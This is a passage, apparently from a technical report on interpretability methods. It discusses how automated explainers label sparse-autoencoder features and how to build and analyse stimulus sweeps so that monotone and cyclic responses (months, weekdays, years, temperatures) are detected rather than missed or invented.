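A sample from all activation levels above zero would include the neighbouring years. Forty random mentions that activate the feature would include about eight for each final digit from 1 to 5. An explainer might detect the pattern, since forty randomly chosen years are unlikely to all end in 1 to 5. But it would have to detect that years ending in 6 to 9 or 0 are missing, and the simpler label "years" fits all forty texts. A few examples from 1986 to 1990, shown with activations of zero, would rule that label out.

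The 2023 prompt included zeros, but mostly for irrelevant tokens. In an excerpt about 1983, the zeros belong to words such as "in" and "the". They show that the feature is inactive on such words, but not that it is inactive on 1986. A zero is useful only if the excerpt also mentions a year on which the feature is inactive. In Neuronpedia's version of the EleutherAI pipeline, the 60% threshold makes even these cases ambiguous. If a text mentions both 1981 and 1983, only 1983 is marked, so 1981, with an activation of 0.31, looks the same as a year with no activation.

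One way to supply relevant examples with zero activation is to test the explanation. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation. The revisions raised the explanations' scores. For the year feature, this method would work if the counterexamples included a nearby year such as 1984 or 1986.

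### Sampling from every level

Sampling from all active levels removes the selection problem for the temperature feature. Forty mentions would include about four from each 4-degree stretch of the scale, and the activations listed beside them would rise steadily with temperature. But the texts would still differ in wording, and the explainer's task would still be to describe what they have in common. The likely result is "mentions of temperature", which covers the whole range but leaves out the order.

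The results from Paulo and colleagues fit this expectation. On average, descriptions from sampled texts scored better than descriptions from top texts, and they held up better on weakly activating texts. For example, from one feature's top texts, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From a sample, it described words for separation in space or time, along with "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy at picking out activating texts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The broader description still did not identify which of these words activate the feature most.

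A broader sample can also obscure a pattern. Another feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the explainer identified this from the top texts. From a sample, it gave a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54, close to chance. Sampled texts are therefore better used alongside the top texts than in place of them.

### Weighted sums of concepts

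Oikarinen and Weng replace the single concept with a weighted sum. Their description of a neuron predicts its activation on an input $x$ as

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Each $c$ is a concept such as "dog", $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the input contains it, and $w$ is its weight. A search procedure adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would not improve the prediction enough. It fits the weights to inputs from the full range of activations, including inputs with little or no response. This addresses both the selection problem and the missing zeros, and it removes the request for a common theme.

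The method found patterns that don't appear in the top examples. For instance, one neuron in ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, but earlier methods had described only the snow. For neurons near the network's output, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged up to 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

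A weighted sum can reproduce a response curve if the right concepts are available. The imaginary year feature needs only five concepts, with weights of 1 for years ending in 3, 0.81 for those ending in 2 or 4, and 0.31 for those ending in 1 or 5. For the version of the January feature that falls to zero in July, the weights would be 1 for January, 0.93 for February and December, 0.75 for March and November, and so on. That requires eleven concepts, one more than the limit, but leaving out June would introduce an error of only 0.07. Ten 4-degree bands would match the temperature line to within 0.05.

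Someone has to put those concepts in the list first. Oikarinen and Weng chose theirs from image labels and about 6,800 English nouns, which would include "January" but not "temperatures from 12 to 16 degrees". They also tested only image networks. Even a perfect set of weights is a table of values in which the order is only implicit. A reader has to sort the months to see that the weights fall and rise again, and nothing in the table marks "December" and "January" as neighbours.

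### Structured pattern languages

Boggust and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and restrict the explainer to writing semantic regexes. These are patterns built from a few kinds of element, which match an exact string, a word in all its forms, or any member of a category. Patterns can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and limited to a context such as politics. For example, the description of the weekday feature is `[:field days of the week:]`.

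These patterns are about as accurate as ordinary descriptions at distinguishing texts that activate a feature from other texts, and they are more consistent. When the explainer was given different sample texts for the same feature, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time. Ordinary descriptions were identical 12.2% of the time with the 2023 method and 0% with Neuronpedia's version of the EleutherAI pipeline. Consistent wording makes it easier to spot two features that do the same thing.

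For ordered and cyclic responses, though, the language is worse, because it cannot express that one match is stronger than another. The developers list "quantification" among its abilities, but this only means that part of a pattern can be optional. The year feature could be described as "years ending in 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5", which would correctly exclude 1986 but treat 1981 and 1983 alike. The explainer also receives only the ten strongest texts, without activations, so it probably wouldn't find even that pattern.

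Boggust and colleagues built their language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding elements for recurring patterns until they could describe every feature they examined. The resulting language has no element for order or amount. Graded features may be uncommon, or people, like language models, may miss them when looking at lists of strong examples.

Their scores, like those of Lee and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues, cannot show which of these explanations is correct. None of the three studies selected features with a known order or cycle and counted how often the explainer reported it. The evidence that explainers tend to miss such structure is therefore indirect. It consists of the arithmetic of top examples, the wording of the prompts, and individual cases such as Goodfire's temperature labels and the position features that T-Tech examined.

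## Building a sweep of ordered stimuli

A researcher who can run the model can build a sweep of inputs directly instead of searching a corpus for suitable texts. A few hundred short inputs are usually enough. The hard parts are changing only the value from one input to the next and choosing values that show the true shape of the activation curve.

### Drawn curves as a precedent

Interpretability researchers used sweeps of images before sweeps of text. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations. Because orientation is cyclic, these neurons are similar to a feature for weekdays or months.

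Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, varied the orientation and curvature, and plotted the activation for every combination. Photographs aren't labeled with which way a curve faces or how tight it is. Photographs alone could also have misled the researchers. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of the neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, so they could reasonably have labeled it "clocks". The best drawings raised activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

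The neuron might have responded to any shape with the right orientation, so the stimuli also included drawings of angles, which are two straight lines meeting at a corner. An angle activated the neuron when one of its lines ran in the preferred direction, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled the preferred curve. In a series of shapes that turned gradually from angles into curves, each rounder shape produced a higher maximum activation than the one before. Colour made little difference.

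Rotating the curves through the full circle also showed, unexpectedly, that curve neurons in two earlier layers have a second, weaker response to curves facing the opposite way. Researchers who tested only orientations near the peak would have missed it.

### From a first label to a set of sentences

A researcher can take candidate variables from the first label. For "month names", these include position in the calendar, season, number of days, word length and word frequency. One set of sentences is enough to test most of them, because the researcher can plot the same twelve activations sorted by each variable. Testing for season requires extra sentences, such as ones set in Australia. If the January feature tracks cold weather, its peak should move towards July in those sentences.

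The next step is to write templates, which are sentences with a gap for the value. Dalili and Mahdavi wrote 16 for months, such as "The contract ends in" followed by the month, and 16 for weekdays. Filling each template with every value gave them 192 month prompts and 112 weekday prompts. Bhalla and colleagues used a single sentence for each variable they swept. One sentence is enough to reveal a curve in the internal states, but not to determine whether a feature responds to the variable or to that particular sentence.

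A template can also push the model towards a certain kind of answer. A prompt with only seven possible answers might itself create seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether the weekday circle is continuous, so in their main tests they avoided questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Weekday names received 74% of the model's next-token probability after such questions, compared with 2% in the plain sentences they used instead.

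If the researcher reads the activation at the value, the templates have to differ before the gap, because later words cannot affect that activation. "On Monday, she missed her train" and "On Monday, the office was shut" give exactly the same activation at "Monday". Twenty sentences that differ only after the gap would count as one template.

### Where to read the activation

The reading position must be the same for every value. One option is the value's own token, or its last token if it has several. Štefánik and colleagues found that the state at the end of a long number still contains information about earlier tokens. Their decoder recovered the token just before the last one with 99% accuracy but almost nothing from five tokens back.

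The other option is to read the activation at a later word that all the sentences share, such as "outside" in the temperature sentences. A feature that only detects a particular token cannot vary there, because the token never changes. But the model may no longer represent the value in the same way by then, so a flat curve at the later word does not prove that the feature ignores the variable. Reading at both positions requires no additional runs.

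It also helps to record the encoder's output before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Cammarata and colleagues did this for their neurons to see how close each was to responding. One of them, neuron 3b:379, was active in only 11% of cases. If a version of the January feature were active in just five months, its values before ReLU would still rise and fall over the full year, showing that April is close to activating the feature and July is far from it. The final description should still give the response as zero in both months, since the decoder receives zero. Recording the earlier value is also useful in a TopK autoencoder, where a zero can mean that other features were stronger.

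### Outside the expected range

The values should run well past the range the label suggests. A feature labelled "extreme heat" should be tested on temperatures from far below freezing to far hotter than any weather. If its activation is still rising at 300 degrees, it is probably not a weather feature, and sentences about ovens would be a sensible next test.

A sweep also needs non-members, words that fit the gap but are not values of the variable. They serve the same purpose as the angles did for the curve neurons. When the variable is the month, the most informative non-members are the closest ones, such as seasons, holidays, and years, as in "The contract ends in 2019". More distant non-members help identify features that respond to the sentence regardless of which word fills the gap. In addition to their sentences about dates and places, Dalili and Mahdavi wrote ten templates about everyday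 objects, in which something "needs a new battery" or falls from a shelf.

### Averages, spread and natural text

Every value should appear in every template, and the researcher averages each value's activation over all the templates. When Gupta and colleagues put all seven weekdays into the same web excerpts and subtracted each excerpt's average, the scatter fell to about a third. The number of texts needed for a given precision grows with the square of the scatter, so the matched design needs about an eighth as many.

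The spread around each average is worth keeping. If a feature responds to months only in sentences about deadlines, and half the templates are about deadlines, the average curve has the right shape but half the height. A description based on that curve would be wrong about the strength of the response in every sentence. A plot with one line per template would show the two groups.

The spread can also differ from value to value. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences and measured how far each number's internal states were from their average. Smaller numbers had a larger spread. The spread closely followed how common the number is in ordinary text (rank correlation of about 0.84), perhaps because common numbers occur in more varied contexts. Subtracting each sentence's average removed most of the trend. Five sentences give only a rough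 estimate of spread, but the result is a good reason to calculate error bars separately for each value.

The last step is to repeat the sweep on natural text, since a model may process a series of near-identical sentences differently from ordinary writing. Štefánik and colleagues fitted some number decoders to synthetic arithmetic and others to sentences from sources such as medical and culinary texts. The decoders fitted to natural text worked on both kinds of input, but those fitted to arithmetic did not carry over to natural text.

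A sweep of months can be built from natural text in two ways. One is to take excerpts that contain a month and swap in each of the other eleven. This keeps the rest of the wording fixed but makes some excerpts implausible, such as one about a Christmas party in July. The other is to leave the excerpts unaltered and average the activations for each month. Every excerpt then stays plausible, but the wording varies with the month. If the two curves agree, neither weakness is likely to explain the result. If only the unaltered excerpts show a winter peak, the feature may be responding to mentions of snow and Christmas rather than to the month.

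One should also check how often the feature is active on the variable. When Dalili and Mahdavi looked for month features, they kept only those that were active on at least 20% of the natural occurrences of at least one month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens.

### Properties that change along with the value

Even in perfectly matched sentences, changing the value also changes other properties of the word, such as its length. Month names are an unexpectedly bad case. From January to December, they have 7, 8, 5, 5, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 7, 8 and 8 letters. The long names are mostly in autumn and winter and the short ones in spring and summer, so a smooth yearly wave that peaks in November accounts for 77% of the variation in length. A feature that responded more strongly to longer words would therefore look cyclic. Adding more templates would not fix this, but abbreviating the names would,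 because "Jan", "Feb", "Mar" and so on all have three letters.

Numbers have a similar problem where the digit count changes. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the internal states of six models for numbers around 10 and around 100. The distances mostly followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, but pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were further apart than that difference predicts. Control tests at 15, at 150 and at the border between cold and hot temperatures showed little or no extra distance.

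In four of the six models, the number of tokens also changes at 10. The two Llama models use one token each for "9" and "10" yet have the same gap, so choosing values with equal token counts is not enough to avoid it. Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55% to 63% of the variation in distances to the logarithm of the number, and 8% to 15% to digit count.

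A single feature can respond to how many digits a number has rather than to its size. Suppose a feature is inactive on one-digit numbers and equally active on all two-digit numbers. In a sweep from 1 to 20, its activation has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number, which looks like strong evidence that the feature tracks size. In a sweep from 10 to 99, its activation is constant. Using only numbers with the same digit count, or spelling the numbers out as words, avoids this mistake.

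Splitting a value into several tokens also causes a problem when the researcher reads activations at a later word. A two-token value shifts every later token by one position compared with a single-token value, and some features depend on position. Gupta and colleagues kept positions constant by using modifiers of exactly two tokens, web excerpts of exactly 16 tokens, and models in which every weekday is a single token.

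Word frequency is harder to hold constant because small numbers are much more common than large ones. The activation of a feature that responds to common words would fall as the numbers increase, so the feature could easily get the label "small numbers". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) faced the same ambiguity when testing how well language models count. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size. To separate the two, the study picked out numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as common as the two numbers on either side. If a feature's activation jumps at those numbers and drops back afterwards, the feature is probably responding to frequency.

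The training texts of most models are secret, so number frequencies have to be estimated from other text. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used the phrase-counting tool infini-gram to search Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens. The searches included a space on each side of the number, so a search for 12 would not count 2012.

Some variables need extra words, such as "early" and "late" for the time of day. A sweep that adds words should also include unrelated modifiers of the same length as controls, such as "very rainy", which Gupta and colleagues used.

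### Step size and false periods

A badly chosen interval between values can hide a cycle or make a false one appear. The ten-year feature, which peaks in years ending in 3 and falls to zero three years away, shows both problems.

A sweep from 1903 to 1993 in steps of 10 years gives an activation of 1 every time, so "twentieth-century years" seems a fair description of the feature. If the sweep starts from 1900 instead, the activation is 0 every time, and the feature seems not to respond to years at all.

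Steps of 9 years are worse because the result looks informative. The years 1903, 1912, 1921 and so on up to 1993 have these activations:

$$1,\ 0.81,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31,\ 0.81,\ 1$$

Anyone would conclude that the feature responds to the beginning and end of the century and is inactive in the middle. A longer sweep would repeat the pattern every 90 years. Each step falls one year short of a full cycle, so it takes ten steps to get back to the same last digit. In general, if the true period is $P$ and the step is $s$, the false period is

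$$\frac{s}{\left|\,s/P - k\,\right|}$$

where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $s/P$. For $P = 10$ and $s = 9$, this is 9 divided by 0.1. When the step is a multiple of the period, the denominator is zero and the curve is flat. The activations themselves are correct, and sorting them by last digit would recover the real curve. But the sweep does not show that this is the right way to sort them.

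Steps of 5 years give only two points per cycle, so the result depends on the starting year. If the sweep starts in 1903, the activations alternate between 1 and 0. If it starts in 1900, they alternate between 0 and 0.31, so the feature looks weak and appears to peak at years ending in 5. Neither sweep shows how quickly the activation falls on each side of the peak.

The step between values has to be shorter than half the period to detect a cycle reliably, and it should be much shorter to show the curve's shape. A step of 1 is the safe choice for years and other whole numbers. Temperatures and other continuous quantities have no smallest step, so it is better to space the values unevenly so that no single false period fits them all.

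Periods of ten are common enough that the step size of a numeric sweep matters in practice. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle. A sweep over 10, 20, 30 and so on keeps the last digit fixed, so it cannot reveal any response to that digit.

### Statistics that name a shape

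A person can judge one response curve by eye, but screening thousands of features requires a statistic. Rank correlation is the usual choice for monotone curves. It compares the order of the stimulus values with the order of the activations. It is 1 if the activation always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. Because it ignores the size of each change, it also works for monotone curves that bend.

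For a cycle with $n$ values, one gives each position $p$ in the list an angle $\theta = 2\pi(p-1)/n$ and fits a single wave to the activations:

$$a = b_0 + b_1\cos\theta + b_2\sin\theta$$

Here $b_0$ is the average activation, $\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2}$ is the height of the wave's peak above that average, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ together give the peak's angle. The fit's quality is the share of the variation in activation that it explains.

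Take the version of the January feature that falls to zero in July. Its activation is

$$a(m) = \frac{1 + \cos\big(2\pi(m-1)/12\big)}{2}$$

in month $m$, with January = 1. From January to July, the activations are 1, 0.93, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.07 and 0, and they rise again through the same values to 0.93 in December. The cyclic fit is exact, with $b_0 = b_1 = 1/2$ and $b_2 = 0$. The rank correlation with month number is about −0.23, which most people would take to mean that there is hardly any relationship.

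The rank correlation also changes with the starting point of the list. It is +0.23 if the list begins in July and +0.74 if the list begins in April, as some countries' financial years do. With the April start, the feature appears to rise steadily through the year. For a variable without a real first value, the rank correlation mostly reflects the choice of starting point. The quality of the cyclic fit is the same for every starting point.

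The cyclic fit gives fairly high scores even to curves that are not cycles. A straight line over twelve values gets 63%, so two further checks are necessary.

The first is a shuffled-order control, which assigns the measured activations to the values at random, repeats the fit many times, and counts how often a random order scores as well as the real one. Random orders score $2/(n-1)$ on average, which is 18% for months and 33% for weekdays. A feature that is active on only one day scores exactly 33% in every order, so the control correctly gives no evidence of a cycle.

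Seven days can form only 360 different circular orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so even a perfect match for a weekday feature has a 1 in 360 probability of occurring by chance. In a screen of 10,000 features with no real order, about 28 could match perfectly, so weekday candidates from a large screen need a second test on new templates. Chance matches are much less of a problem for months, because twelve months have nearly 20 million circular orders.

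The second check is the wrap-around test. A feature passes if the gap between its activations at the two ends of the list is no larger than the largest gap between other neighbours. For the January feature, the gap between December and January is 0.07 and the largest gap elsewhere is 0.25, so it passes. The straight line passes the shuffled-order control, since only about 1% of random orders would fit as well, but it fails the wrap-around test because the gap between its ends is 11 times as large as any other.

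| Response over a list of twelve values | Rank correlation | Variation explained by the cyclic fit | Gap between the ends, relative to the largest other gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | 1.00 | 63% | 11 |
| January curve, list starting in January | −0.23 | 100% | 0.27 |
| January curve, list starting in April | 0.74 | 100% | 1 |
| Smooth peak at the seventh value | 0.23 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Active on the first value only | −0.48 | 18% | 1 |

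None of these statistics can show whether the feature with the smooth peak at the seventh value is cyclic. It could be a July feature with the same curve as the January one, shifted by six months, or a feature for school grades 1 to 12 that is strongest at grade 7 and falls off on both sides. The twelve activations are the same in both cases, and both features pass the wrap-around test because they are almost inactive at both ends of the list.

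To distinguish them, we need another feature of the same kind that peaks near the end of the list. A December feature with this curve has an activation of 0.93 in January, whereas a grade 12 feature would be about that active for grade 11 but should be inactive for grade 1. If no such feature turns up, "strongest in July, falling to zero in January" is a safe description, but "follows the yearly cycle" goes further than the evidence.

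Strong activation at both ends of a sweep can pass the wrap-around test, but it doesn't prove that the variable is cyclic. A feature for extreme temperatures might be equally active at −20 and 120 degrees and inactive at 50. Extending the sweep would show that temperature isn't cyclic, because the activation would stay high or keep rising beyond both ends. A sweep of months can't be checked this way because it already includes all twelve.

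Reversing the list is an easy way to catch errors in the analysis itself. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a decoder to all but one of the weekdays or months and tested whether it could identify the missing one. In every model, it identified six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months, failing only on Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the failures moved to Sunday and December, so they apparently came from how the decoder handled the first position, not from how the models represent those days and months.

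### The variable that nobody varied

These statistics apply only to the variable in the sweep, which someone has to think of first. Cammarata and colleagues ran into this limit in a later layer of the same vision network. When they showed neuron 4a:406 curves at different orientations, it responded to upward-facing curves and, for no obvious reason, to curves at two other angles. Photographs revealed that the neuron detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The relevant variable was the tilt of a circle in three dimensions, but the sweep contained only flat curves.

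The line-position features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a similar case in text. They seemed only vaguely related to newlines until researchers varied the line width. If the researchers had instead varied the number of words in the sentence or the kind of document, the curves might well have been flat, and the features would have kept the label "newlines".

A flat curve therefore rules out only one variable in one set of templates. Differences between templates can help find others. If changing the value makes little difference but some sentences activate the feature three times as strongly as the rest, something else in those sentences matters, and reading them in order of activation may suggest what to vary next. If the relevant property is the same in every template, the differences between them give no hint. An agent that designs its own tests can try more variables than a person would have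 patience for, but it still has to think of the right one.

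## Showing the sweep to a language model

A finished sweep is a short list of values and the activation each one produced. A person could glance at it and see, for example, that the activation is highest in January and lowest in July. The best evidence on whether a language model can do the same comes from benchmarks on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly traffic. These benchmarks include questions about trend (a long-run rise or fall) and seasonality (a repeating pattern), which correspond roughly to monotone and periodic response curves.

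### Trend and seasonality benchmarks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Time Series Feature Understanding*, Fons, Kaur and colleagues (2024) generated artificial series of 30 to 150 points and asked five models questions such as "Is a trend present in the time series?" They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.79 on trend and 0.94 on seasonality, or 0.89 and 0.98 when it reasoned step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.45 and 0.43, no better than guessing. Llama 2 and Vicuna did only a little better, but Phi-3, a small model, scored 0.72 and 0.82.

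GPT-4 could tell that a pattern repeated, but apparently not whether it had a fixed period, a shifting period or several overlapping ones. It did far worse on this task, scoring 0.17, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time if the three types were equally common.

*MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has harder questions. Its artificial series mix a trend, a repeating pattern (seasonality) and noise in random proportions, so the repeating pattern has less than a tenth of the total weight in about a fifth of the mixtures. Some questions require the model to judge whether the seasonality is weak, medium or strong. Given the numbers as text, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting correctly answered 53% of the multiple-choice questions on trend and 51% of those on seasonality, while GPT-4o scored 51% and 36%. When GPT-4o was given a plot instead, its scores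 rose to 60% and 64%.

On real series the advantage of plots was limited to trend:

| Percentage correct on real series | Trend: numbers | Trend: plot | Trend: both | Seasonality: numbers | Seasonality: plot | Seasonality: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 76 | 75 | 61 | 56 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 70 | 73 | 57 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78 | 84 | 81 | 67 | 59 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 84 | 86 | 69 | 63 | 71 |

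Human experts scored 59% on trend and 67% on seasonality. The trend questions must therefore involve more than noticing that a line goes up, so the models' scores probably understate how well they read a simple curve.

*From Consistency to Complementarity* (2026) has results for newer models on cleaner artificial series. GPT-5.2 answered 97% of the categorical questions about seasonality correctly, whether it was given the series as numbers or as plots. Gemini 3 Pro got 96% with numbers and 95% with plots. On trend questions, both models scored between 76% and 81%. These models are about a year old, and current ones are unlikely to do worse.

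The difference between 97% and 51% on seasonality probably comes mostly from differences in the questions asked. Recent models recognise a clear repeating pattern almost every time, but judging a faint one or grading a pattern's strength is much harder. Feature sweeps can produce both clear and faint patterns.

### From time series to sweeps

Some of these results apply directly to feature sweeps. GPT-4 found the highest value in a series every time, so a current model should easily write "strongest in January" from a table of twelve months. A sweep over the years 1900 to 1999 also closely resembles a benchmark series, since it has 100 points and the ten-year feature would peak ten times.

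The benchmarks test for patterns that repeat within a series, but a sweep of months or weekdays covers its cycle only once, so nothing in it repeats. An explainer has to compare the two ends of the list to apply the wrap-around test, and a model could score 97% on seasonality without making that comparison.

Short sweeps are also more sensitive to noise. If one peak out of ten is too low, the other nine still show the pattern, but in a sweep of weekdays one bad average is a seventh of the data. The explainer therefore needs to be given how much each average varies between templates, because "Tuesday 0.62, give or take 0.20" and "Tuesday 0.62, give or take 0.01" should lead to different descriptions.

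The biggest difference is that the points have names. The explainer has already learned that January comes after December and before February, so no one has to explain the order. But this also lets it write a plausible description without using most of the data. Given only that a feature is strongest in January, it could predict that the feature is next strongest in December and February and weakest in July, and for a smooth cyclic feature it would be right.

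One can test whether the explainer is relying on its knowledge of the calendar by replacing the month names with "item 1" to "item 12" and stating that item 12 is next to item 1. If the explainer finds a cycle with the names but not with the numbered items, it probably relied on the calendar.

### Five ways to present the same activations

The simplest input is a list of pairs in no particular order, such as "October 0.50, June 0.07, January 1.00". A model shown this list may sort the months into groups. In the version of the January feature that falls to zero in July, five months have activations of 0.75 or more, and a model might summarize them as "winter months". That summary treats the five alike and leaves out April and October, which have half the maximum activation. Sorting the pairs takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave them unsorted.

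An ordered table removes that problem but makes the list seem to have a real beginning and end, which splits the January feature's winter peak in two. A second copy of the table that starts in July keeps the peak together. Using the same two starting points for every feature is better than centring each table on its peak, because centring would put even a noisy flat curve's highest value in the middle. Printing the year twice in a row is worse still, because any list printed twice repeats, even a steady rise.

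Adding a column to a table can help a model recognize one shape and make it worse at recognizing another. Fons and colleagues added a column of arrows showing whether each value was higher or lower than the one before. GPT-3.5's score for classifying trends rose from 0.74 to 0.92, but its score for detecting seasonality fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Arrows leave out the size of a change, so a step from 0.50 to 0.51 looks the same as a step from 0.50 to 0.93. On a noisy flat curve, half the arrows would point up and half down, and a short run of either could look like a trend.

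A plot shows the overall shape at once, but its scale can mislead. Suppose a weekday feature has activations of 0.99, 1.01, 1.02, 1.01, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 from Monday to Sunday. This feature is flat for nearly all purposes, but plotting software that fits the vertical axis to the data will stretch the differences over the full height of the plot and make them look like a wave. The plotting code that Yin and colleagues published lets the software scale the axis this way. The axis should instead run from zero to the feature's maximum over ordinary text.

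Unlike separate dots, a line between the points also suggests that the feature has values between Tuesday and Wednesday. The evidence on weekdays is against this.

Plots are also a poor source of exact positions. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) gave models the same series as text, as a plot or as both, and asked them to match series over time. Most models did better with the plot than with the text, but they still made errors about exactly when something happened. An explainer that sees only a plot could easily put a March peak in April. Adding the numbers to the plot often lowered accuracy for older models such as GPT-4o but raised it for the newer InternVL3 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did best with both the plot and the numbers in tests by Yin and colleagues.

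The fourth option is to compute statistics and put them in the prompt. Yin and colleagues tested this by retraining ChatTS, a language model with an added component for reading time series. They used simple statistics, such as the length, the minimum and maximum, and the first and last values. Accuracy at choosing the right description for a series rose from 21% to 46%, and at choosing the right series for a description from 24% to 59%. On questions about features and reasoning in real series, accuracy rose only from 37% to 38%. The statistics helped where the answer depended on quantities like those in the prompt.

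The same would probably be true of a sweep, so the choice of statistic matters. An explainer that receives only a rank correlation will probably miss the January feature's cycle, and one that receives only the quality of the cyclic fit may report a cycle in a steady rise. Explainers should therefore receive the activations along with any statistics.

Finally, the explainer can write and run its own code. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared this with reading the numbers directly. On a benchmark of 746 questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b answered 65% correctly from the numbers alone, 70% with code alone and 78% with both. Random guessing would have scored 40%. On the 2,000 questions from Fons and colleagues, the figures were 56%, 63% and 66%. A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, did worse with code alone than with numbers alone, but also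 did best with both.

Rechtorík and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b classify the errors of both models, including its own. Models given only the numbers usually failed because they had no workable method. Coding agents often chose a suitable test and then misinterpreted the result. An agent could easily make the same mistake with a sweep. A standard frequency analysis of twelve steadily rising values shows the strongest cycle at twelve steps because the list has twelve values. An agent that doesn't know this could report a yearly cycle in a feature that only rises.

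For seven weekdays or twelve months, an ordered table with two starting points and the spread of each average is probably enough. Code and plots are more useful for 199 years or 150 temperatures, because a long table is tedious to read and small irregularities can hide the overall shape.

### Cycles suggested by the prompt

So far the danger has mostly been that an explainer misses an order. One that has instructions to look for a cycle may instead find one in noise. Suppose that a feature responds equally to all $n$ values and that its measured averages differ only by random noise of the same size at every value. The probability that the best-fitting single wave explains at least a share $r$ of the variation is

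$$(1 - r)^{(n-3)/2}$$

if the noise follows a bell curve. For twelve months, a wave explains half or more of the variation in about 4% of flat features. For seven weekdays, it does so in 25%. In a screen of 1,000 flat features, then, about 250 would have a weekly pattern that an explainer could describe with some justification. The prompt "describe how this feature follows the week" would turn many of them into false reports.

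Models can also answer from the question and make little use of the data. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested four specialised systems on the same questions with the series intact, altered or missing. ChatTS answered 59.9% of pattern-recognition questions correctly with the series and 59.2% without it. TimeOmni-VL answered 58.4% correctly with the series and 58.9% without it.

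Removing the series changed 31% of ChatTS's answers and 48% of TimeOmni-VL's, so both systems used it to some extent, but about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the values, which destroys any trend or cycle, the two systems still gave their original answer about half the time. Both models are fairly small, and a leading model may well do better. But a prompt that mentions months and asks about a pattern also gives a strong hint, so with any explainer it is worth checking whether the answer comes from the prompt instead of the data.

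A model may also give the same answer to a yes-or-no question every time. GPT-4 answered "no" whenever Fons and colleagues asked whether a series was stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each of the four systems gave the same answer to every question about anomalies when the series was missing. An explainer could easily do this with "Is this feature cyclic?", and if it always said yes, it would score very well on a set of real month features.

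A better prompt has the explainer choose among the four shapes: flat, monotone, single-peaked and periodic. Including "flat" makes it clear that finding no pattern is acceptable. The prompt must also include instructions for a list that covers one cycle, because the apparent shape depends on where the list starts. One can first ask for the shape around the circle, then separately ask whether the two ends of the list match.

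The options should also include "none of these." A feature for verbs that express possibility might be active on "May" and no other month, which gives its sweep a single peak unrelated to the calendar. If the activation also varied irregularly among the other months, none of the four shapes would fit.

Asking the model to choose among shapes doesn't remove bias completely, since it can still favour one label. The alterations that Chen and colleagues used make good controls. For each real sweep, the explainer also gets one with the activations shuffled among the months, one with every activation set to the average, and one with only the month names. If it reports a cycle in 30% of the shuffled sweeps, its report of a cycle in a real sweep is weak evidence. When given only the names, it should answer that there is nothing to describe.

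### Explainers that read the internal vector

Some recent explainers skip the sweep. They insert a vector, a list of numbers from inside the model, directly into the internal state of a language model, which then describes the vector in words. This might avoid the bias of top-activating examples, because the explainer isn't given any.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder direction to the states of a language model reading a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the feature's description. The decoder direction is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt state when it is active. For a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the trained model wrote "forever", the word on which the feature is always most active.

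However, the training data reintroduces the bias of top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues trained their best model on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels, which other language models had written from top-activating examples. They also scored it by how often its descriptions agreed with such labels, which ranged from 52% to 81% across test sets. A model trained this way learns to write category labels, and describing a yearly curve would not raise its score. None of the reported tests covers order or cycles.

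The decoder direction also does not determine the encoder's threshold. In the January formula, the constant $k$ depends on this threshold and determines whether the feature is active all year or only in January. If two features had the same decoder direction but different thresholds, SAEVerbalizer would receive the same input for both, so it could not distinguish a feature that is active all year from one that is active in only one month.

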